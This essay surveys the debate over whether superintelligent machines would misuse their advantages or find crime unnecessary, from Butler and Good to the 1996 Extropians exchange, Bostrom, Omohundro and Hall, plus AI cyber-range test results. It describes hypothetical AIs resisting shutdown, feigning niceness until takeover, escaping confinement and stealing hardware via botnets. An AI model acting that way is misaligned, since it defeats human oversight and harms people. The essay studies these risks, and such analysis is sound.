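# Would superintelligent machines misuse their power, or would intelligence make crime pointless?

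## How the question arose and what its terms mean

In an old dispute about artificial intelligence, one side argues that a machine far more capable than people could use its abilities against them, either on its own initiative or on the orders of whoever controls it. The other side argues that such an intelligent machine would have little reason to use crime or force, because it would get more of what it wants through trade, persuasion and lawful work.

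Both positions took clear form in August and September 1996, when a few people debated them by email. Most of the ideas were older, and some date back to an 1863 letter to a newspaper.

### The terms

The usual definition of *superintelligence* comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *FAQ: Superintelligence*, Bostrom (1998) called it any intellect that "greatly outperforms the best human brains" in nearly all areas, among them social skills, scientific creativity and general wisdom. A machine that excelled only at mathematics would not qualify. Social skills matter here because a superintelligence would be better than any human at persuading people, an ability useful for both honest negotiation and fraud.

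Bostrom left open what a superintelligence is made of (a computer, a network, a brain with extra circuitry) and whether it is conscious. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom also mentioned a distinction between weak superintelligence, which is roughly a human mind running very fast, and strong superintelligence, which is better in kind. Speeding up a dog's brain, for instance, would not turn it into a human one. He suspected that the line between weak and strong may not be sharp.

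An *advantage* is an ability or resource in which a machine exceeds people, such as speed, memory or ease of copying. A machine can have several advantages without being superintelligent. The British statistician I. J. Good gave an early example in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he observed that machines could link up closely enough to act as a single machine, whereas the members of a human committee can only talk to each other.

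*Misuse* is the use of an advantage in a way that seriously harms people, whether the machine or its human controller decides on it. A *crime* is an act that the law in force forbids and punishes. *Coercion* means getting others to comply by force or the threat of harm, as opposed to trade or persuasion. These often go together, as in extortion, but they need not:

- A machine that empties bank accounts with forged instructions commits a crime and threatens nobody.
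- A tax office that threatens to seize a defaulter's house is coercing the defaulter, and lawfully.
- A machine that does someone's job better and for less money may ruin that person while it breaks no law and makes no threat.

Even if a superintelligence could never gain from crime, people might not be safe from it. It could still harm them legally, including in ways that lawmakers had not thought to forbid.

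The last term, the *incentive to crime*, is what an agent expects to gain from a crime, minus what it risks and what it gives up by not acting lawfully. Suppose a clerk could embezzle $10,000, with a one-in-ten chance of a $50,000 fine, or earn $4,000 honestly with the same effort. Subtracting the expected fine and the honest earnings gives an incentive of 10,000 − 5,000 − 4,000, or $1,000, so a clerk who cares only about money steals. If the honest work paid $8,000, the incentive would be minus $3,000 and the same clerk would stay honest. Greater intelligence could plausibly raise the takings and lower the chance of getting caught, but it could also raise the earnings from honest work. Much of the dispute is about which effect is larger.

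### From Butler to Vinge

Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, sent a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* under the name Cellarius. In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler (1863) argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, with usefulness to humans taking the place of natural selection. In time they would hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". He called for every machine to be destroyed at once, and said that if people found this impossible, it proved they were already becoming the machines' servants.

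The tone is mock-solemn, and it is hard to say how much of this Butler meant. He also set out the case for the other side. Machines would have no evil passions, jealousy or avarice. They would also need people to build, feed and repair them, so they would have reason to treat people kindly, much as a farmer looks after livestock. Butler recognized that this second reason would hold only until machines could reproduce without human help, which he thought very remote.

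The computer made the prospect less remote. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of many of the early statements, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing as writing in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

Good returned to the subject for more than a decade. In a 1959 paper, which Muehlhauser also quotes, he predicted that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He wrote that this would lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass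 all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

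Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". The value could be negative partly because the human race might become redundant.

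By the end of the decade, Good was asking for an organisation to deal with the dangers. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) makes this proposal and, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, explains why people could not rely on switching off the power. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and suggest paying them well. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Nearly every step before the last is advice that people are free to reject, and involves no crime or coercion. By the time the machine uses force, no human operators are left to switch it off. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", just as they should with politicians.

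None of this strictly requires a superintelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988, in a passage also included in Muehlhauser's timeline, that machines "merely as clever as human beings" would have enormous advantages in competitive situations and threaten human existence. He wanted to go ahead anyway, because he expected a deadly virus or an asteroid to arrive sooner or later and thought that only a large, competent and fast-growing culture had a chance of surviving such events indefinitely.

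The last important early statement came from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Some people hoped to keep a superhuman machine locked up and use only its answers. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, asked the reader to imagine being a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Given years of its own time, the prisoner would surely find a way out. At that ratio, ten years of the prisoner's thinking take a little over five minutes of the jailers' time. Vinge complained that Good had not followed his own idea to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and that the physical extinction of the human race was one possible outcome. But he too offered an argument for the other side, that humans see competition as deadly because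 of how they evolved, and a mind built from scratch might be much more benign.

### The exchange of 1996

The email argument took place on the Extropians mailing list, which dates from 1991. Its members were largely transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Many transhumanists hoped to become superintelligences themselves, so the list's members were not inclined to fear the technology.

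The thread was titled *Thinking about the future*. On 26 August Anders Sandberg, writing from a Swedish technical university, suggested that people were unlikely to create successors that would out-compete them. He thought the new minds would probably settle into a somewhat different niche. For example, beings built by nanotechnology might prefer the asteroid belt to Earth, because Earth has corrosive air and a deep gravity well. They might then trade with the humans who stayed behind.

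Max More, the president of the Extropy Institute, answered the same day that people and superintelligent machines might at first share the same space. He expected superintelligence to arrive before really good robots did. The new minds would then exist in the computer networks that people already relied on for crucial functions, where they "could exert massive extortionary power, if they were so inclined". If they still needed people to do physical work, people would keep a strong position. Even so, More wanted researchers to pay attention to the values they were building into the machines.

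His short message raises three issues, and the replies divided along them. The first is ability, or whether a superintelligence could extort or destroy. The second is motive, which More covered with "if they were so inclined". The third is restraint, or whether something outside the machine, such as its need for people to do physical work, would hold it back regardless of its motives.

Robin Hanson, then at the California Institute of Technology, thought More attributed restraint too much to values and too little to social institutions. He argued that the United States is usually at peace with Mexico for reasons that have little to do with how much Americans value Mexican lives, and that affection is not the main reason tall people have not slaughtered short people. Armies deter nations, laws deter criminals, and people need each other. He concluded that people would have little to fear from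 AIs that owned property and took part in the same institutions, except that an AI might do a person's job better and for less.

Bostrom asked Hanson whether he meant that society shapes people's values. Hanson said no, and claimed instead that legal and military *deterrence* works across a wide variety of values. Deterrence prevents an act by making its expected punishment exceed its expected gain. If Hanson's claim holds for machines, nobody has to solve the problem of what they want. But it assumes that someone can catch and punish them, which Hanson and Bostrom went on to argue about.

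Sandberg answered More's extortion scenario differently, writing that any superintelligence could work out that humans react irrationally to extortion. He did not develop the idea, but it is an early version of the view that a clever enough agent would see coercion as a poor method.

On 29 August another member of the list asked why the machines would want to destroy people. Dan Clemmensen's reply the next day introduced the most durable idea in the thread. He believed that the superintelligence that matters is one whose goal is to become more intelligent, because each gain in intelligence would help it make the next. At first it would use people as people use each other, by contracting for services in writing or by telephone. Within days or weeks it would have its own automated tools and would no longer have a practical need to preserve humanity. Even if it had no wish to destroy anyone,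 it might turn the mass of the solar system, most of which is in the Sun, into computing units, and humanity would perish as a "trivial side effect".

This is Butler's dependence argument, with its exception moved from the distant future to the first few weeks. Clemmensen offered the timing as a belief and did little to defend it. The side-effect claim requires a machine with enough power, a goal that uses up what people live on, and no goal of keeping people alive, but it does not depend on the timing.

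Bostrom made the strongest claim about what such a machine could do on 3 September. He imagined one a million times faster than any human brain, with memory to match. It might steer a society towards disaster through subtle suggestions that each seemed reasonable, while appearing decent throughout. He thought that a malicious machine, if it were the only one of its kind, would probably be able to annihilate humanity within decades. That claim assumes malice, and the next day Bostrom listed three ways a machine might turn out bad: programming accidents, ill-meaning builders and a convergence of moral views. Hanson granted that a single hostile machine far ahead of everyone else would have the world at its mercy, but doubted that any one machine would get so far ahead.

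Clemmensen thought a machine that set out to destroy humanity could do it within weeks rather than decades, and that a machine whose goals did not include actively preserving humanity would probably destroy it anyway, as a side effect.

The objection about motive came from Eric Watt Forste. He accepted that a superintelligence intent on destroying civilisation could succeed, but doubted that it would keep that aim, because pursuing it would interfere with so many other projects that would benefit from cooperation with people. He asked for solid counterarguments. Clemmensen replied on 4 September that a machine might decide that its goals, whatever they were, required as much computing capacity as possible, and convert all available resources into it. The machine would do this without wanting people dead, which was the motive Forste had argued against.

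## The argument that machines would misuse their advantages

Clemmensen's reply to Forste was one part of a larger argument, which other writers filled in over the next two decades. It has three premises:

1. Machines will have large advantages over people.
2. Those advantages will give the machines, or whoever controls them, power over people.
3. The machines or their controllers will use that power in ways that do serious harm.

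The conclusion depends on all three premises. Forste accepted the first two and doubted the third. Hanson doubted that any single machine would get far enough ahead of the others for the second to be true.

### The advantages

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) gives a detailed list of the advantages open to any mind that runs on a computer, whether an AI or an *upload* (a human mind transferred into software).

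The most obvious advantage is speed. A mind that runs just 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month of extra thinking time every year. At the millionfold speed that Bostrom imagined in 1996, a machine would do a million days of thinking, or about 2,740 years' worth, in one calendar day. If its operators went home for eight hours, it would have about 900 years to think unsupervised.

It is less clear that hardware could deliver this. In the years before Sotala wrote, computers had gained power mostly by running more processors side by side, and many tasks do not divide up neatly. Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a fraction *f* of a task can run in parallel, *n* processors speed it up by a factor of

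1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

Suppose a machine has a million processors and 95% of its thinking can run in parallel. The other 5% has to happen one step after another, so extra processors don't speed it up. The machine would then think 1 / (0.05 + 0.00000095), or just under 20, times as fast as it would with one processor. In a calendar day it would do about 20 days of thinking, instead of the 2,740 years it could do if all its thinking ran in parallel. Sotala thought the extra processors would still be useful as something like a larger working memory, letting the mind follow more lines of thought at once and take more into account before deciding.

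Physical processes also limit the advantage of speed. A machine that needs a part delivered or a chemical reaction to finish has to wait, just as a person would. Extreme speed therefore helps most with thinking and with work done over a network, such as planning, programming, trading and fraud.

The advantage of copying depends much less on guesses about hardware speed. A human child takes two or three decades to become productive, and Sotala cited an average cost of $216,000 to $252,000 to raise one for the first 18 years in the United States. Bostrom noted in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000) that once the first AI exists, another one costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it.

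Sotala also estimated how many copies a machine could make by stealing that hardware. Criminals already do this with *botnets*, networks of other people's computers that they have secretly taken over. The arithmetic goes roughly like this:

- A volunteer computing project with 290,000 machines reached about 10^15 calculations per second, or 3.4 billion per machine.
- If future personal computers are a hundred times faster, each one manages 340 billion.
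- A botnet of 350,000 computers, the largest size in the studies that Sotala cited, would then manage about 1.2 × 10^17.
- If a mind needs 10^13 calculations per second, the botnet can run 12,000 copies.

Sotala called this relatively conservative, but the answer depends heavily on the last assumption. If a mind needs 10^14, as Bostrom suggested in 1997, the botnet could run 1,200 copies. If it needs 10^18, the bottom of the range Sotala cited for an upload running in real time, the botnet could not run even one. Sotala added that a machine might not need to steal hardware, because it could get it through its owner or a front company. Each new copy that earned more than its upkeep would then pay for itself.

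A machine could also edit its own design. It could make thousands of copies of itself, change each one slightly, test them for a long time and delete the ones that came out worse. Better software can matter more than better hardware. Sotala cited a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved 43 million times between 1988 and 2003. Faster computers accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. But a machine that edits its own motives may end up *wireheading*, which means changing itself so that its goals only seem to be achieved.

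Coordination is probably the advantage most directly relevant to crime. The economist Mancur Olson showed in 1965 that large groups of self-interested people have trouble working together even for goals they all share, because each member can leave the effort to the others. Copies of one mind with the same goal, and no particular attachment to their own survival, would not have this problem. They could also share skills as soon as one copy learned them. Human criminals spend a lot of effort guarding against partners who might talk to the police, which a gang of such copies would have much less need to do. Not every digital mind would be like this, and Sotala thought that uploads might cooperate no better than the people they came from.

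One objection is that organisations already have many of these advantages. A corporation or a government is more powerful than any individual, and on this view AI would make organisations stronger without changing anything fundamental. Sotala answered that an organisation can add people but cannot make them think faster or redesign their brains. Organisations also become less efficient as they grow, and small groups inside them can take over their goals.

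The first premise could still weaken if hardware stops improving or if minds turn out to be hard to modify. General intelligence could be a large collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, in which case self-improvement would be slow. Even then, machines could be copied, since copying a mind does not require understanding it.

### From advantages to power

A chess program that beats every human has a large advantage at chess, but that advantage gives it no power over anyone. The second premise therefore needs an account of which abilities would give a machine power and why.

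Bostrom offered one in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the sixth chapter, he named six "superpowers" that would be particularly important to a machine that wanted to take control of the world:

- intelligence amplification, to make itself more capable
- strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition
- social manipulation, to win support and escape human control
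- hacking, to steal hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research, to create military force and surveillance
- economic productivity, to earn money for everything else

An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world. A machine would not have to start with all six superpowers, because strong skills in AI research might let it build the others. In Bostrom's scenario, the machine improves itself, then makes a long-term plan while pretending to be nice. It acts openly only in the final stage, which might begin with killing people to remove opposition.

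Bostrom's main analogy for why intelligence would bring this much power was the human species, which has a somewhat better brain than other apes and vastly more control over the world. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the summary quotes, replied that a much larger increase in brain size came earlier in evolution and brought no such gain in power. Bostrom also compared the relation between a supercomputer and a human to that between a human and a mouse. Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but does not rule over mice.

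The alternative explanation is culture. People 20,000 years ago were probably about as intelligent as people now, but they had no farms, writing or engines. One participant in the reading group argued that most of the growth in human power since then came from knowledge, tools and institutions that accumulated over many generations. If so, intelligence alone achieves little, and a brilliant machine might be as limited as a brilliant person born in the Stone Age.

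Another participant replied that Stone Age humans had already spread over the whole planet, which chimpanzees never did, so whatever set humans apart was useful long before writing. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) described humans as the first and possibly the dumbest species able to produce a technological civilisation. On that view, human performance is a poor guide to what a better mind could do with the same culture.

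The best reply accepts the cultural explanation. A machine built today could start with most of what people have written down. If humans became powerful because they could pass on knowledge, a machine that could store, retrieve and transmit knowledge better should benefit from the same process. The organiser of the reading group made a version of this point. Sotala's copies, which can pass complete skills to each other, would be an extreme case.

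This works for knowledge but less well for institutions. A machine does not acquire property, legal standing or other people's trust by reading about them. When the reading group discussed an AI trader that accumulates trillions of dollars, one member said the world would permanently close the stock markets before it tolerated that much dominance by a single actor. That may be too confident, but a fortune is only worth something while other people honour the owner's claims. The cultural objection is therefore strongest against kinds of power that depend on other people's consent, which control of a hacked computer network does not.

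### Hacking as a test case

Researchers can also measure hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests AI models on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that requires a 32-step attack. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The simulated company was small and weakly defended.

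On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy. As the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains, this network has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gave these figures for three OpenAI models:

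| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive wrote that it had expected the range to hold for a lot longer.

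The test conditions favoured the models. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the testers had disabled the safeguards that apply in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert defenders would presumably be harder to break into.

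Even so, this is strong evidence that AI can cheaply turn knowledge into control over other people's systems. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for this kind of ability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Constantin reported that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at launch and that the institute thought its results supported the rating.

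None of this amounts to a superpower in Bostrom's sense. The test involved one network at a time, while his standard is the combined capability of everyone else, including defenders with their own AI. But a weaker version of the second premise now looks hard to deny. Machine abilities can give great power to whoever directs them, well before any machine can overpower the whole world. The range results are not evidence of what a machine would choose to do with that power, because the institute set up the network for the models to attack.

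### Where the harm could come from

In 1996, Bostrom listed three things that could make a machine bad: accident, a bad group of makers with military or commercial purposes, and moral convergence. He used "moral convergence" to mean that sufficiently intelligent beings might tend to arrive at the same values, and that those values might favour getting rid of humans.

This list explains how a machine could turn out bad. It does not quite cover a machine that works perfectly and belongs to someone who gives it bad orders. To test the third premise, it is more useful to ask who, if anyone, is aiming at the harm:

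- **A person.** An obedient machine carries out the orders. The closest match on Bostrom's list is the bad group of makers, although the person could also be a customer or a thief.
- **The machine.** Its makers may have given it harmful aims deliberately or by mistake, or it may have reached them through moral convergence.
- **Nobody.** The machine pursues an aim that looks harmless, and people suffer as a by-product. This is a kind of accident, in which the program does exactly what its makers wrote and they failed to see what that would lead to.

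### Misuse by people

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, treat malicious use separately from rogue AI. Their example of a malicious actor is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. In March 1995, five of its members released a toxic liquid on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. The attack, which did not involve AI, was meant to bring about the end of the world, according to Hendrycks and colleagues.

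One worry is that when many people have access to a dangerous technology, it takes only one of them to cause a disaster. By one estimate, 30,000 people have the training and equipment to create new pathogens, and on this argument the risk rises in proportion to that number. Suppose, for illustration, that one capable person in a million would attempt an attack. The expected number of attempts would be 0.03 among 30,000 people, but 30 if AI assistance raised the number of capable people to 30 million. The weak point is the assumption that advice from a machine makes someone capable, since laboratory work also takes equipment and practice. But the calculation does not depend on the machine having any motives.

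A 2022 experiment, which Hendrycks and colleagues also describe, shows that a machine's abilities may depend little on the purpose they serve. Researchers changed an AI system that designed non-toxic drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents.

An argument about the machine's incentives cannot rule out misuse by people. Even if a superintelligence acting for itself would never gain from crime, an obedient one acts for its owner, so the relevant incentive is the owner's.

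Suppose an extortionist expects to make $20,000 by breaking into a company's network, faces a 1% chance of a $500,000 penalty, and could earn $2,000 honestly in the same time. If human specialists charge $30,000 for the break-in, the incentive is 20,000 − 30,000 − 5,000 − 2,000, or minus $17,000, and the extortionist leaves the company alone. If a machine can do the job for $168, the median cost on Zero Energy, the incentive becomes 20,000 − 168 − 5,000 − 2,000, or $12,832. Apart from the $168, these figures are invented, and a real break-in could cost much more. The calculation includes nothing that the machine itself stands to gain or lose.

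However, the same machine could also do honest work for its owner. If it raised the honest earnings from $2,000 to $15,000, the incentive would fall to minus $168 and the crime would no longer pay. So the claim that intelligence provides better options than crime could apply to owners as well, but it would then depend on what owners want and what else they can do, and it would hold only for those who mainly want money. Better-paid honest work would not have stopped Aum Shinrikyo. It would also do little to deter a government that uses AI for censorship and mass surveillance, another danger that Hendrycks and colleagues list. Such a government can make its own conduct legal, in which case it commits no crime and risks no punishment.

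A machine could prevent such misuse by refusing to help, and the safeguards on public models are meant to make them refuse. But as the institute's tests illustrate, someone with enough control over a model can switch the safeguards off. In 2000 Bostrom observed that if people could control the motivations of artificial minds, these could become a class of highly capable "slaves", though he doubted the word fitted machines that wanted only to serve. Good hoped for a docile machine, but a perfectly docile one would harm other people if its owner asked, even if it never turned on the owner.

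### Machines with harmful aims

Most of the writers who worry about superintelligence reject the popular picture of a dangerous machine that hates people or resents working for them. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that a "robot rebellion", in which AIs develop a primate-like resentment of their low status, belongs to science fiction. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) borrowed Yudkowsky's example of old magazine covers that showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had probably never asked whether a giant insect would find a human attractive. In the same way, people who expect a machine to crave status or revenge are projecting motives that evolution gave to humans.

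Harmful aims would therefore need some other source. The simplest is that the makers want them. An army might deliberately build a machine that aims to destroy its enemies. Bostrom argued in 1996 that this problem could spread. A group that builds the first superintelligence is presumably powerful already, and its success would make it more so. The group's values would then be likely to end up in later machines too, even if the first machine did not help build them.

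People could also give a machine a harmful aim by mistake. The drug-design researchers reversed their system's aim on purpose, but the change was simple, and it is easy to imagine someone making a similar one by accident. Such a mistake should be easier to notice than a subtle one, at least while the machine is still weak enough to correct.

Moral convergence is the strangest of the three origins, because the machine's intelligence would lead to the harm. Bostrom imagined machines that "just see the truth" that annihilating humans is for the best, and added in parentheses that perhaps people should then let it happen. He gave no reason to expect that this would be the truth. If intelligence leads to correct values, those values could just as well protect people. According to the *orthogonality thesis*, intelligence need not lead to any particular values, because more or less any level of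 intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

If malice were the only danger from machines themselves, the third premise would be fairly weak, because careful people could avoid building malicious machines.

### Harm as a by-product

The by-product argument is meant to show that avoiding malice is not enough. Clemmensen sketched it in 1996, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro developed it more systematically in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will develop certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These drives are *instrumental goals*, which an agent pursues as a means to other ends.

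His example was a robot that wants only to win chess games. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of his presentation at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, goes through the steps:

1. The robot chooses the actions that it expects to result in the most wins.
2. If someone switches it off, it wins no more games, so it has a reason to prevent that.
3. If someone changes its goal, it will win fewer games in the future, so it has a reason to protect the goal.
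4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more space, time, matter and energy, so it has a reason to acquire them.
5. Its goal gives no weight to the people who get hurt along the way.

The second step does not require the robot to value survival for its own sake. Suppose it expects to win a million more games if it stays on. It has a 1% chance of stopping the person who wants to unplug it, and trying would lose it the equivalent of 100 wins. Resisting therefore gains 10,000 expected wins and loses 100, so the robot resists. If its makers had included a penalty of a billion wins for injuring someone, and resisting carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of injury, the expected penalty would be a million wins and the robot would let itself be unplugged. The danger comes from what the goal leaves out, and the makers would have to anticipate every omission.

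Omohundro also gave a reason to expect advanced machines to be this single-minded. An agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it will travel in circles, and anyone who notices can take its money at every step. A machine that can inspect and modify itself would want to remove such flaws, and would end up behaving as if it were maximising a single measure of success. Bostrom thought this was too strong, because an agent that never meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and fixing them takes effort.

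Bostrom preferred to avoid the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Many people with very different aims file tax returns, he noted, but nobody has a drive to do so. His version, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, is that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He included better thinking and better technology among them, along with self-preservation, stable goals and resources.

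Even a modest goal might not prevent all this. Bostrom considered a machine whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there were 32, and then to check again. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but if using resources had no downside for the machine and it had no better use for them, it would never have a reason to stop.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' blog post *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) criticises Omohundro for treating the kinds of AI that already exist as goal-seekers in this dangerous sense. An ordinary chess program is a poor example because it searches only through positions on a board. However good it gets at chess, nothing in its search corresponds to unplugging, money or people. Omohundro's argument applies to systems that can predict how their actions will affect the wider world, including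 themselves. That excluded almost everything in 2008, but it excludes much less now that models can work their way through an unfamiliar company network, building their own tools as they go. The argument also requires a system to have a fixed final goal that it would protect at other people's expense, and the range results do not show that such models have one.

A more serious difficulty is that the argument shows that a machine would want resources, but not that it would steal them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, wrote that if others have resources, a system will be motivated to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Trade, which comes first on that list, is quite different from the rest. Omohundro suggested that a chess robot that needs money could rob a bank, but it could also earn the money by giving chess lessons.

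Omohundro did not think the harm was inevitable. He compared the chess robot to a human sociopath and gave figures that put sociopaths at 4% of the population but more than half of those convicted of serious crimes. He also pointed out that laws and their enforcement usually keep sociopaths from doing harm. He recommended giving machines cooperative goals and creating similar laws for them.

Bostrom acknowledged that a machine may not find it worthwhile to get more resources when doing so takes a lot of effort or resources. If other agents of similar power exist, the machine also has to consider how they will react, and he admitted that the resulting strategic considerations were not well understood. His clearest examples involve a machine with no serious rivals.

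He also described a machine that wants only to calculate digits of pi. It might treat people well for a long time, if that was the best way to get more digits. But it would destroy the human species as soon as it expected to get more digits that way than by continuing to cooperate.

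## The argument that intelligence makes crime and coercion unnecessary

Bostrom's pi-calculating machine would cooperate with people only until it had a better option. Optimists think an intelligent machine might find cooperation the better option more or less forever. The fullest early statement of their case is "The Age of Virtuous Machines", a chapter of the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall's 2007 book *Beyond AI*. Hall thought it almost certain that someone would build a "superhuman psychopath", meaning an AI without a conscience, probably within two decades. But he gave AIs in general "a very good chance of being better moral creatures than we are", and many of his reasons rest on the idea that crime and force are bad ways to get things.

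### Five separate claims

The case combines five claims, which rest on different assumptions. Some could be true while others are false.

| Claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| An able machine earns more by lawful means | Lawful work is open to it, and crime would get in the way of that work |
| It foresees the long-run cost of cheating | Others can recognise a cheat and shun it, and the machine needs them |
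| It lives long enough to be caught | Someone will still be able to punish it when the truth comes out |
| It lacks anger and the drive for status | Its makers leave these out, and serious harm mostly comes from them |
| It has better tools than force | Those tools can get it whatever force could |

Hall's evidence on earnings was that career criminals tend to be poor and less intelligent than average, and that lawful countries are rich. He cited World Bank figures from 2006, which put average wealth in high-income countries at $439,063 per person. Only about $86,000 of that was natural resources, factories, roads and other things an invader could seize. The other 80% was intangible, roughly half of it people's skills and half the value of institutions. A machine that conquered a rich country and got rid of its people would therefore destroy most of the country's wealth.

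But these values depend on what people want and can do. A machine that mainly wanted sunlight and metal, and had robots to do its work, would be little worse off without human skills. The figures also compare whole countries. A country is better off when nearly everyone obeys the law, but a lone thief may do best in a rich country full of trusting people.

Hall's argument about cheating relied on the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran tournaments in which computer programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with each other or cheat. The program "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, did very well. With commonly used payoffs, two cooperators get 3 points each, two cheats get 1 each, and a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5. Over ten rounds against tit for tat, a player who always cooperates gets 30 points and a player who always cheats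 gets 14. Hall expected machines to keep track of far more partners than people can, so honest machines could find each other and leave the cheats behind.

However, a player who cooperates for nine rounds and cheats in the tenth gets 32. Foresight helps a machine avoid cheating too early, but also helps it recognise the last round. A machine that is about to stop needing people is in roughly the same position as a player in the last round.

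Hall argued that a long lifespan discourages crime because "forever is a long time to try to hide an illicit deed". If a crime has a 1% chance of coming to light each year, it has a 61% chance of staying hidden for 50 years but less than a 1% chance of staying hidden for 500. This should worry a machine that expects the police to be stronger than it by then, but should matter much less to one that expects to be beyond anyone's reach. A long life also makes permanent control more valuable.

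Hall thought anger had some use, because a thirst for revenge deters attackers, who know the victim will pursue them even when it isn't worth the trouble. But police deter attackers better, and where there are police, anger is more often a handicap. He gave the example of poker players who lose their temper, play aggressively and lose money. He also wanted to leave out of machines the human "pecking order", the feelings about rank that let an authority override a person's conscience. He cited Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people obeyed a scientist's orders to give others what they believed were painful electric shocks.

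A machine without that weakness would be harder for a bad owner to misuse, but also harder to sell to some owners. Hall wrote that a machine able to question its orders on moral grounds was "anathema" to the military, which sponsored much of the most advanced research.

The better tools Hall had in mind were trade, which he thought would stay worthwhile even between very unequal partners, and trustworthy promises. A machine could publish its program so that others could check that it would keep its word. That would remove one reason for threats, since a party that can trust a promise doesn't need to enforce it. But this works only if the published program is the one actually running and someone can predict the machine's behaviour from it. Current AI models consist of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers whether a model would keep a promise.

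### How other projects could damp down a destructive aim

Forste started from a harder case in 1996, a machine that already has some wish to destroy human civilisation. His argument goes like this:

1. The machine values many different things and works on many projects at once.
2. Many of those projects go better with human cooperation.
3. Destroying civilisation would end the cooperation and set those projects back.
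4. The machine weighs what it would gain from destruction against these losses, and the losses are larger.
5. The destructive aim keeps losing to the other projects, so it has less and less influence on what the machine does.

Forste called this "damping". He compared it to the way human bloodlust usually loses out to the desire for sex, money and "power-by-consent", because violence is a poor way to get these in a modern society. He thought the effect was weaker in violent societies and suspected that superintelligence would make it stronger.

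The fourth step depends on whether the machine would gain more from destruction than it would lose by going without human help. Suppose a machine values destruction at 500 points and has 20 projects, each worth 100 points with human help and 60 without it. Destruction would lose it 20 × 40, or 800 points, so it leaves people alone. If it had only 10 projects, it would lose 400 and go ahead. It would also go ahead with 20 projects if better robots raised the value of each project without human help to 90, because it would then lose only 200. A more capable machine may well have more projects, but it may also need less help with each one.

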